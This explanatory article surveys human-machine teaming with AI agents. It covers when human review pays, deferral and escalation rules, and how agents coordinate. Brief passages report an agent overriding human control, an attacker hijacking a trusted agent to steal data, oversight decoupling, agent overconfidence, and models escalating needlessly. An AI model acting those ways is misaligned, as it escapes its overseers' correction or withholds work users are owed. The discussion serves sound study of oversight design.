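# Human-machine teaming with AI agents: when agents should coordinate on their own and when they should work closely with people

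## What autonomous coordination and close human integration mean

Human-machine teaming is the study and design of work that people and automated systems do together. Much of the older research concerns military crews, remotely operated vehicles and robots. The field now also covers AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act over several steps, for example by running code, changing an account or messaging another agent. A company can let these agents coordinate a job among themselves and report at the end, or have a person work on it with them.

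Suppose a customer requests a refund because a £180 coat arrived torn, but the courier's log records that it was delivered undamaged. In one version, three agents settle the dispute. An intake agent reads the complaint and asks the customer for a photograph, a records agent fetches the order and the courier's log, and a policy agent compares all of this with the shop's rules. The agents message each other until the policy agent pays or refuses the refund. Staff, who wrote the rules, see the case afterwards in a weekly list, or sooner if the agents get stuck.

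In the other version, one agent works with a clerk. The agent fetches the same records and drafts a refund. The clerk notices that the coat in the photograph is the wrong colour and asks the agent to check what the warehouse packed. The warehouse had sent a coat that another customer returned, so the clerk changes the refund to an exchange and releases it.

In autonomous coordination, agents divide, exchange and check work among themselves, while people set the goal and see the result or the exceptions. In close human integration, a person and an agent depend on each other during the work, through shared planning, frequent exchange or approval of steps. The two differ in coupling, which is how much and how often one party needs information or action from another to continue its own work.

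Coupling among agents and coupling with people vary separately, so more of one does not have to mean less of the other. Suppose the shop keeps its three agents but requires a clerk to inspect the photograph before any payment above £100. The agents exchange as many messages as before, but the payment now waits for a person who may ask questions and change the outcome. A lone agent that tidies address records overnight has almost no coupling of either kind. The mode applies to each step rather than to the whole product, so fetching the courier's log and judging a torn sleeve can call for different modes within the same case, depending mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and who could catch it.

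### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of how people and machines divide work, written for remotely operated undersea equipment. It runs from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting without the person. At the levels between, the machine suggests actions, waits for approval, or acts and reports afterwards. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build in-house, still begins its account of autonomy with this scale.

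A single automation rating doesn't describe the clerk's version of the refund well, because the agent gathers the evidence unaided but the clerk makes the decision. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates four stages of a task separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The clerk's refund scores high on gathering, fairly high on analysis, low on choice and high on execution.

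They also warn that automation changes what people do, as well as taking work away from them. A clerk who used to read the courier's log now reads an agent's summary of it. She still makes the decision, but if the summary leaves out the colour of the coat, she has no reason to ask about the warehouse. Rating only the decision stage would miss this change.

Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. Even the four-stage ratings compare only how much of the work a machine and a person each do. They leave out what the records agent needs from the policy agent, or what the clerk needs from either.

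### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a paper on robot design, starts from those needs. It criticizes the usual method, in which a designer splits a job into tasks and assigns each one to a person or a machine. This makes coordination look finished even though the tasks still depend on one another.

Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties use to manage dependencies in joint activity. Some dependencies are required ("hard") because one party lacks something it must have. For example, the policy agent may have no authority to pay more than £100. Others are opportunistic ("soft"), where help isn't necessary but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when the intake agent mentions that the customer has already written twice today. Johnson and colleagues think that managing soft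 dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

Each remedy can also create a new dependency. For example, a blind person relies on a guide dog to get about, and the dog then relies on the person to choose the destination. Similarly, when the shop adds a clerk because its agent cannot judge torn cloth, the clerk depends on the agent for a usable photograph.

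Three requirements follow, and they apply in both directions:

- **Observability** means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible, and that the others can read them. The clerk needs the photograph, the log and the rule that the agent applied. A line that reads "refund recommended" is not enough. The agent, for its part, needs to register that the clerk has already telephoned the customer.
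- **Predictability** means that others can rely on a party's actions when they plan their own. The clerk has to know that no payment leaves before she releases it, every time.
- **Directability** means that a party can influence what the others do, and they can influence it. If the clerk can only press "approve" or "refuse", she cannot send the agent back to the warehouse records, and the exchange never happens.

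The same requirements hold when no person is present. If a records agent returns a blank when the log is missing, the policy agent has to guess whether the courier reported nothing or the search failed. Agent protocols, the shared formats in which agents exchange messages, can carry that distinction if somebody includes it. Johnson and colleagues ask that each requirement be met only enough to support the chosen relationship, and note that too much information can be as harmful as too little.

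Designers use a table to work out who must see, predict and direct what. They list the subtasks and the capacities each one needs, then rate every possible performer as able, not fully reliable, insufficient alone or incapable. They also rate whether each possible helper's assistance is impossible, required, or useful for reliability or speed. These requirements follow from the combinations of performers and helpers that the designers decide to support.

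The team used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which remote operators guided a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The network delay was at least half a second, so an operator could do little to help the robot balance, and it had to walk by itself. The operator could easily recognise the hose, but the robot could not. Neither could position the hand with full reliability, so the team designed the system to let either do it.

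Then the team tried to automate the grasp with a recorded script, but the script kept failing. The robot could not check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. The engineers next let the operator preview each step and play the script one step at a time. This was still inadequate because any failure meant abandoning the script and recording a new one. They then let the operator change, repeat or skip a step, which worked. The team used 50 scripts across five competition runs. Half ran without intervention and eight failed, but the team recovered from every failure.

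The team beat 25 others, scoring 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is weak evidence for the method, because the entries differed in many ways and the winners are describing their own work. The history of the script is more persuasive, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the operator's means of seeing and steering improved, although the paper gives no failure counts for the earlier versions. A person can also be essential even when rarely involved. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient on-screen model of the arm, but the team reports that three of the five runs would have failed without the direct joint control used for the remaining 1%.

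### Five roles for the user

Interdependence analysis is thorough but slow because it goes subtask by subtask. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a quicker approach for language-model agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies each role to the refund.

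| User's role | Who plans | What the user can do | The refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Call on the agent for help; approve anything it proposes | The clerk works the case and asks the agent for the log |
| Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the work; take over at any time | The clerk studies the photograph while the agent searches the records |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Give preferences, request changes, pause the work | The agent runs the case and asks how lenient to be with a regular customer |
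| Approver | The agent | Clear blockages; confirm or reject consequential actions | The agent settles the case and the clerk confirms the payment |
| Observer | The agent | Read the logs; use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays and the clerk can only watch or shut it down |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists Feng and colleagues' scheme, which names the human's role, alongside scales that name the AI's role, so the same name can refer to either one. On one of those scales, a "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person calls on it, while in Feng and colleagues' scheme the consultant is the human and the agent leads.

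Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate it by describing how one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, would handle the same request at each level of autonomy. The request is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. When the user is a collaborator, she edits the plan and does the data analysis herself. When she is an approver, she sees the plan, but the agent does not ask for her opinion of it and interrupts her mainly for a password or a software key. These examples are hypothetical, but the claim hardly needs a trial, because a developer can plainly make a highly capable agent stop and ask.

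The claim is weaker in the other direction. A developer can set a poor agent to run alone, and Feng and colleagues accept that this may be fine for simple, well-defined tasks, but the agent will fail on harder ones. Their proposed test of autonomy also depends on capability. The tester first runs the agent with no help, then adds approvals, then consultation and so on, and the agent's level is the one at which it first reaches a set standard of accuracy. A more capable agent would pass earlier. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is sensible, and the developer can choose any level below that limit.

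They also separate autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent's tools limit its agency, so an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised and do little harm. The shop can therefore also control its agent by capping how much it can pay, instead of asking a clerk to watch every payment.

In this scheme, the "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another agent. The records agent can therefore work closely with the policy agent while the clerk only approves, so the two kinds of coupling are again separate. Feng and colleagues expect problems when every agent gives its user the same role. If every agent needs an operator, they all wait for instructions. If every agent treats its user as an observer, communication may become so sparse that people struggle to steer or audit the system.

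The approver is the hardest role to classify. Formally, it is a type of close integration, since the work stops until a person answers. But Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" and point out that if one simple approval is the only safeguard against a dangerous result, the agent is about as risky as one that needs no approval. Whether the clerk's confirmation is an effective check depends on what she can see and change before she gives it.

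### Teammate or tool

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review written by an expert committee with military uses in mind, makes the case for treating people and AI systems as a team. The committee defines a team by its members' interdependence. A soldier relies on a rifle and a map, but they are not teammates because neither has a role of its own to coordinate with his. People who report separately to an officer and take separate orders are not a team either. An AI system can meet the definition if it acts with some independence and if its work and a person's work depend on each other. The committee adds that teams can adapt and back each other up in ways that individuals cannot, and that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. It acknowledges that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being effective teammates, and values the model partly as a target.

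Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, rejects the teammate metaphor. He wrote in 2021 that a perfect teammate sounds appealing, but asked, "will users be misled, deceived, and disappointed?" He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves a person's goals and the person remains in control. The committee replied that team members need not be equal in ability, responsibility or authority, and that soldiers have long worked with animals.

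The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, because the committee also holds that the human should be in charge. In practice, the word "teammate" may lead a clerk to credit the agent with a colleague's judgement, and the word "tool" may lead a designer to forget to make the agent report what it is doing. A better test of either design is whether it meets the conditions for meaningful human control that the National Academies take from a NATO working group. The person needs to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour and be able to affect it, which is close to the three requirements of Johnson and colleagues. The person also needs freedom of choice and enough time, and a clerk with forty refunds an hour to clear may have neither, even with every control on her screen.

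Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes these three levels, called perception, comprehension and projection, from Mica Endsley's 1995 work. The clerk perceives that the log and the photograph disagree, comprehends that the courier inspected the box and not the coat, and projects that the money will go out tonight once she approves. Team members' awareness of the situation must match well enough for them to coordinate, and the theory assumes that repeated exchange brings it into closer agreement.

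Lou and colleagues doubt that this holds for agents with open-ended behaviour. Such an agent picks and revises its steps as it goes, perhaps faster than a person can follow. It produces fluent explanations whose basis is hard to check. It may also change from one case to the next, because its developer has updated the model or it has stored new memories. What the clerk learned about its habits may then be out of date, and repeated exchange could reinforce a misunderstanding instead of correcting it. They call the result "oversight decoupling", in which person and agent agree about the state of the task but the person has lost track of how the agent is deciding.

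This conceptual commentary reports no experiment, so how often it happens is an open question. A refund agent with fixed steps and a frozen model would show little of it. The argument doesn't favour Shneiderman either, since a tool that changes between uses is also hard to control. Lou and colleagues recommend that a person should have to authorise the agent again before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to outside systems, which either side could accept. Their analysis covers one person and one agent. A clerk responsible for three agents, each revising its plan in response to the other two, has more to keep track of, and they leave such cases to future research.

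## How to decide which mode a step calls for

A person's check on an agent's work is worth having when the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. How much harm it prevents depends on how often the agent gets the step wrong, how bad a mistake would be, and whether anyone could undo it. It also depends on how many mistakes the person catches, whether they answer in time, and whether they know something the agent doesn't.

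### When review pays

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices for a firm, and a bookkeeper could check each payment before it leaves. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of wrong payments that the bookkeeper catches, and c the cost of one check. Without her, the firm expects to lose p × L per payment. With her, it spends c every time and still loses p × (1 − d) × L to the mistakes she misses. Review is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

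p × d × L > c

Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, a wrong payment costs $500, and a check costs $1.50. Without review, the firm loses $10 per payment on average. A bookkeeper who catches 80% of the mistakes saves $8.00 per payment, well above the cost of the check. She has to catch 15% for the firm to break even. If she catches only 13.6%, she saves $1.36 and the firm loses 14 cents on every check.

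When the catch rate is low, the firm may do better to improve the check than to let the agent run alone. At these values of p and L, a check that catches 80% of mistakes is worth up to $8.00. The firm could give the bookkeeper five times as long per invoice, or put the purchase order next to the invoice on her screen, and still save money if that made her good at catching mistakes.

L depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake, which requires noticing it in time. Suppose the bank will recall a payment for a $20 fee if the firm notices the error the same day. If the firm always notices, L is only $20, the good bookkeeper's check saves 32 cents per payment, and the firm should pay first and check later. If it notices half the time, the average loss is $260, her check saves $4.16, and review before payment is worthwhile again.

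Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, turn this into a principle they call justified delegation. A firm should let an agent do more only where the firm has evidence that it can, among other things, detect failures, recover from them safely and keep people in control. They present this as a heuristic, not a tested law. In the research they reviewed, the evidence that agents can operate more kinds of system was more convincing than the evidence that they complete tasks reliably or recover from errors. Researchers had also tested some of the safeguards only in environments they could reset, whereas a firm can't reset a supplier's bank account.

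The cost of delay belongs in c. If the bookkeeper's queue makes the firm miss a $5 discount for prompt payment, the check costs $6.50. If a step cannot wait, d is zero for a person who answers too late, however skilled she is. Someone who takes over unfinished work also needs time to understand it.

The person's knowledge mostly affects d. A bookkeeper who sees only the invoice can catch slips, but one who also knows that the delivery never arrived can catch a wrong payment even when the invoice looks correct. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, sorts work partly on this basis. When the knowledge is still tacit, meaning an expert hasn't managed to write it down, Weiss recommends giving the AI small instructions and correcting each response. When the task is self-contained and well understood, the expert can delegate it and review at least a sample of the results. Weiss offers no data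 for these patterns and assumes the user can judge the output. For a novice, d may be low under either arrangement.

### What the rule leaves out

The bookkeeper will also stop some correct payments. If she refuses 5% of them, and each refusal costs $40 in late fees and apologies, the average cost of reviewing a payment rises by $1.96. The good bookkeeper still saves the firm well more than she costs. The poor one now loses the firm $2.10 per payment instead of 14 cents.

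Averages also hide rare disasters. If one payment in ten million could cost the firm $5 million, perhaps because a fraudster has taken over the agent, that risk adds 50 cents to the expected loss per payment. But if losing $5 million would bankrupt the firm, it has reason to spend far more than 50 cents per payment on prevention. Its own records probably contain no such loss, so it can't estimate the rate from them. Ordinary mistakes can also come in batches. If an update makes the agent misread one supplier's currency, it will misread every invoice from that supplier, and last month's 2% error rate won't predict tomorrow's.

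Some checks apply no matter how large the benefit of acting is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) presents a framework for deciding whether an agent should stay silent, ask, assist or act. It scores each option by its benefits minus drawbacks such as interruption and lost privacy. It keeps authorization out of the score, because otherwise a large enough benefit could make up for not having permission. An agent that does not know whether it has permission may ask for it but may not act.

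### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The review rule offers two choices, but an agent can often ask a question instead of submitting finished work. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when software should ask the user. His test system, LookOut, read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar with a draft appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

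Horvitz assigns every outcome a utility between zero and one, and the system picks the option with the highest expected utility. The utilities below are invented to show how this works.

| LookOut's choice | User wants the calendar | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If p is now the probability that the user wants the calendar, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.25, asking is best between 0.25 and 0.8, and acting is best above 0.8.

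The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. If she is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when p is between 0.5 and 0.6. If a question is worth only 0.55, LookOut should never ask, and should either act or leave her alone. Horvitz also notes that inaction is worse when the user is rushed, which lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds. It also waited before offering help, and waited longer after a long message, because users needed more time to read it before they were ready to schedule.

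Several groups have since applied this reasoning to language-model agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent ask when the expected gain from an answer exceeds the burden on the user. Across four domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, their method matched or beat their best hand-tuned thresholds. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead gives the agent a budget of interruptions. In its tests, an adapted value-of-information rule asked roughly as many questions as the budgeted agent but earned 4.5 fewer points of reward. That comparison used three GPT models and one threshold, and did not test the rule in its original setting.

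An agent may also be able to look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search or ask a busy person, and finds that the best policy is to ask after a fixed number of failed searches. In its worked example, the agent should ask immediately if asking costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

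Horvitz's scheme suits questions about what the user wants, such as "Do you want to schedule this?", because the user knows the answer and will rarely get it wrong. A user could often be wrong about a question like "Is this refund correct?", so the designer would have to lower the utility of asking it. The stakes were also low in LookOut, because the user could just close a calendar window when the system guessed wrongly.

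### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, developers train a model to hand over the cases that a person would handle better. They need records of past cases that include the details, the expert's decision and the true outcome. From these they train a classifier, which gives answers, and a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The best policy, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on the case.

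The model should defer when the expert is more likely to be right, which is not always when the model is unsure. A model that is only 60% sure should keep a case if the expert would be right half the time, but a model that is 90% sure should defer if the expert would be right 97% of the time. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes that one earlier method trained the classifier without regard to the expert and compared their uncertainties only afterwards. The paper instead trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, by adding "defer" as one more possible answer and rewarding it on cases where the expert was right.

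The expert can beat even the best possible classifier by knowing something the classifier's data leaves out. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) models this by giving the expert a separate source of information. A refund model given only the courier's log could learn that clerks who can see a photograph do better than it does on torn clothes, and send those cases to them. It would need enough past cases in which somebody later established what had happened to the clothes, and many firms don't keep such records.

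Handing over a case is also different from having someone check it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior agent that can pass its task to a senior one. Leaving aside the cost of the junior's remaining work, the junior should pass the task on when its chance of success is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's chance of success, γ is the cost of passing the task on, and L is the loss from a failure. Suppose the bookkeeper is the senior and gets 95% of invoices right when she works from scratch. An agent that gets 98% right should keep them, even if her time is free. She may still be useful as a checker, because spotting the agent's mistakes can be easier than avoiding her own.

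Most work on learning to defer assumes that the expert performs equally well all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A rejector, the component that decides which cases go to the expert, would send too many cases in the late morning if it were trained on average performance. Mou and colleagues instead feed the rejector the expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions, and this version outperformed the standard one on three tasks with simulated experts. In real use, that record can include only cases that the system sent to the expert and that someone later verified.

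The method is also harder to apply to agents. A classifier only chooses from a fixed list of answers, but an agent may take forty steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the next. A clerk who takes over at step thirty has to work with whatever the agent did in the first twenty-nine, so the records of how clerks handled fresh cases are a poor guide to how well she will do.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

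All of these methods need probabilities, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the agent how sure it is. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the rule that an agent should escalate, or refer the case to a person, when its confidence in its own work falls below 1 − c/L. This is the review rule with d set to one, since they treat the person's answer as correct by definition. For the invoices, the agent should pay without review only when it is more than 99.7% sure.

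The rule works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that it succeeds on about 80% of the cases where it is 80% confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). One copy of a model wrote each fix, and another copy read the fix and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
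|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If reviewing a fix costs 30% as much as accepting a bad one, then under the rule the agent should go ahead when its confidence is above 70%. Gemini's average estimate is above that threshold, although 78% of its fixes fail. Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the percentages are out of date, but a firm would still need to measure the gap between estimated and actual success rates for the model it uses.

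Developers can use past results to correct an agent's estimates if they are too optimistic by a steady amount. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this correction removed nearly all of the average calibration error, but it can't help the agent tell good fixes from bad ones. The model gave a working fix a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After correction, nearly every estimate would be near 35%, so the firm would end up reviewing almost all of the fixes or almost none.

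The reviewing copy was less overconfident when asked to look for bugs than when asked whether the fix was correct. Kaddour and colleagues found that this change cut the share of failed fixes to which the models gave at least 70% confidence from 72% to 45%, so nearly half of the failures still looked safe.

Other tests support this. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks and with all three methods of eliciting it. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), an escalation rule based only on stated confidence changed none of the five models' decisions. Indicators drawn from the state of the workflow did better. Some of those five models were small, so these results may not hold for the largest ones.

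DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how models choose between acting and escalating when they don't have to guess their accuracy. They asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and told them how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. Some models preferred to act once accuracy passed about 54%, while others preferred to escalate even above 90%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted which it would do.

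DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fixed this almost completely by training one small model to write out the cost comparison. It then chose correctly in nearly every case, including on a dataset held out of its training. But the prompts still contained the accuracy figure, and when they removed it, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. Developers can therefore teach an agent the arithmetic fairly easily, but they have to get p from somewhere else. The obvious source is a record of how often the agent has got that kind of step wrong, which requires checking a random sample of its work even when it is confident.

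### Experiments on people and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether a person and an AI system together do at least as well as the better of the two alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The difference in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between groups in standard deviations, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations beat people working alone by 0.64. So people usually did better with the AI's help, but they often didn't improve on what it could do alone. On this evidence, Weiss's opening claim that people and AI perform better together than alone is wrong as a general statement.

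When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better party alone, but when they created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 higher. The gain on creation tasks was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was significant.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. Combinations gained 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. One set of experiments tested different tasks with the same design. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the combination 69%. At identifying birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81% and the combination 90%. With the hotel reviews, people must have overruled more correct AI answers than wrong ones, so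 in terms of the review rule, the harm from wrongly refused answers exceeded the benefit from caught mistakes.

These results come from earlier systems. In more than 95% of them, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, unlike an agent that works through a task and reports back. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments in which the designers had assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Those showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be chance. The analysis also excluded tasks that neither party can do alone, and it didn't examine whether someone is accountable for the outcome.

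Later work suggests that the experiments may have put the people in them at an unfair disadvantage. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When participants got this feedback and saw the AI's explanations, the combination tended to beat the better party by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. With explanations but no feedback, it did worse than the better party by 0.31. None of the studies had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain these results. Still, a clerk who never hears how her refunds turned out plausibly can't learn when to overrule the agent, and telling her would take the shop little effort.

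### Whether the person should go first

A firm that wants a person involved must also decide when in the sequence that person acts. The AI commonly produces a range of options and a person picks one. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, question this order with a simulation in which a human and an AI each make a series of small decisions that turn out well or badly. A decision turns out well if the weighted average of recent results is at least one half. The simulated human gives more weight to recent results, while the simulated AI weighs all the results in its window equally.

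Suppose the last five results were three successes followed by two failures. The AI's average is 0.6, so it succeeds next, while the human's is 0.4, so the human fails. The simulated AI therefore tends to continue the pattern it inherits, while the human changes course quickly and forgets more. The pair did best when the AI followed a human who had started well. If the human had started badly, the AI prolonged the failure, and random choices worked better for the remaining decisions. When the AI went first, it could produce more than 3.5 times as many interim solutions as the human later used.

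The main result follows partly from the averaging rule, as Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge. They also say that their work is not a theory of agentic AI, since the simulated AI has no tools or goals. In a small test on real data, they predicted how share prices respond to mergers. In nine of ten comparisons, models that began with variables chosen from expert theory predicted later deals better than a model that began with every available variable and filtered them afterwards. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, and no model predicted better than the past average. The test also used a statistical filter in place of the manager who chooses last.

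This is weak evidence for a general rule about the order of expert and agent work, but it suggests an easy experiment. The firm could have an expert write the specification before the agent starts, rather than sort through its output at the end, and compare the results.

### Decisions reserved for people

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against ever building agents "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They consider values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and argue that the risk to people grows as users give up control. A factual error may lead a simple system to choose the wrong tool, and it can compound in a system with many steps. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control. Misplaced trust adds to the risk, because an attacker who hijacks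 a trusted agent can extract confidential information, use it to damage the user's finances, and find new victims. They think agents offer a better balance of risk and benefit when people keep some control over them.

Mitchell and colleagues reach an absolute prohibition by weighing risks against benefits. A defender of the prohibition could add that nobody can do this calculation for a particular agent that might remove its own limits, because nobody can measure p or L for such a system. Which agents the prohibition covers depends on the definition. Their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would seem to include an ordinary programming assistant. The words "beyond predefined constraints" would exempt an assistant that works inside a sealed test environment, provided the environment stays sealed.

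A ban on one kind of agent does not settle which decisions need a person. The ban would not cover the shop's refund agent, which has fixed tools, yet that agent might close a customer's account for suspected fraud. One view is that the customer is owed a person who can hear her side, change the result and answer for it, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. Others reply that a false accusation harms her whoever makes it, so insisting on the less accurate judge means harming more customers. The two sides may agree on the error rates and still disagree about whether a decision by a person has value beyond its accuracy, which measuring p or d cannot settle.

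The opposite complaint is that compulsory approval of every step adds friction without safety. Suppose the invoice agent takes 50 actions per job, only two of them payments with the risks given earlier. Without review, the expected loss is $20. If each approval costs $1.50, requiring approval for all 50 actions costs $75, so even a perfect reviewer would leave the firm $55 worse off per job. Requiring it for only the two payments costs $3 and, at a catch rate of 80%, saves $16. The extra prompts could also make the bookkeeper less careful with the important ones. If she becomes so used to clicking "yes" that she catches only 13.6% of the bad payments, she saves $2.72 for the same $75.

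Harm sometimes comes from steps that look harmless one at a time, and requiring approval for every step, as some people favour, may not prevent it. An agent with a £100 limit could make three £90 refunds on the same coat, and a clerk who sees each refund separately may approve all three. A limit on the total per order would stop the second refund without taking any of the clerk's time.

The arithmetic is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring human approval for everything than against reserving particular decisions for people. If the shop reserves account closures for a clerk, she needs meaningful control over them, or she will only be signing off on the agent's decisions.

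## How agents coordinate with one another without a person in each step

When steps don't need a person, a firm can give them to a single agent or to a group of agents. A group can work on several parts of a job at once, and its members can check one another. But each agent then sees only part of the job, and the messages between agents can leave out something important.

### One task in a group of agents

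Suppose the coat shop's returns doubled in November, and a manager asks a group of agents to find out why. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. It gives one worker agent the courier's logs, another the customers' messages and a third the warehouse's packing records, because any of these could explain the increase. This is a good split because no worker needs another's findings before it can start.

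The orchestrator assigns the job in a message, which may be all the worker knows about it. If the message says "count the complaints about damage", the worker has to guess which dates to include and whether a customer who wrote twice counts once or twice. The worker then reads 4,000 customer messages and returns a one-paragraph report. The report has to be brief because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, and the orchestrator has two other reports to read.

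The agents may also keep a shared record, such as a table of returned orders that they can all read and edit. The warehouse agent can then look up an order without asking anyone. But a wrong entry affects every agent that relies on it.

Suppose the worker reports 300 damage complaints, but they came from only 180 customers, and the courier's logs show 170 damaged parcels. If the orchestrator compares the two reports, the gap between 300 and 170 gives it a reason to send the count back. If it merely combines them, the manager will read that the courier failed to record 130 damaged parcels. She sees only the final report, so the orchestrator's comparison may be the last chance to catch the double counting.

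### Who knows what, and where an error can be stopped

The shop could have connected the same agents differently.

| Structure | What each agent knows | Where an error can be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | The task and its own work | Only at the merge, and only if the merging step compares the answers |
| Orchestrator with workers | A worker knows its own part; the orchestrator knows the plan and the workers' reports | When the orchestrator checks a report before using it |
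| Peers that negotiate | Its own work and whatever the others have sent | When one peer objects and the others accept the objection |
| Layered hierarchy | A worker knows its part, a middle agent knows its branch, and the top agent knows the branch summaries | At every layer that still has access to the evidence |

An orchestrator is a natural place for a check, but the whole system depends on it. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested what happens when agents drop out at random. A system that sent every result through one coordinator lost more than half its score at a dropout rate of 0.2. In the paper's own design, agents post findings to a shared datastore, and no step waits for a particular agent. This design degraded more slowly, and larger groups held up better than small ones.

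Agents can catch one another's mistakes, but they can also talk each other out of a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents were estimating probabilities and one agent's correct view was lost when the others criticized it. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones turned weak evidence into a confident estimate because none of them checked the earlier agents' findings. These single cases illustrate the risks but don't show how common such failures are.

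A layered hierarchy suits jobs too large for one orchestrator, such as a big programming project. It has more places to check the work, but less of the evidence reaches each higher layer. For example, if some damage complaints were counted twice, a middle agent that can open the customers' messages could see the error. The top agent might see only "damage complaints rose sharply", which is true with or without the duplicates.

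### What the protocols carry

Agents made by different companies need a common format for these exchanges. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as the courier's database, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Version 1.0 of A2A is its first stable specification, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A standardises four things. An Agent Card lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A Task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history. Messages carry text, files, links or structured data. An Artifact is the task's output, such as the count of complaints.

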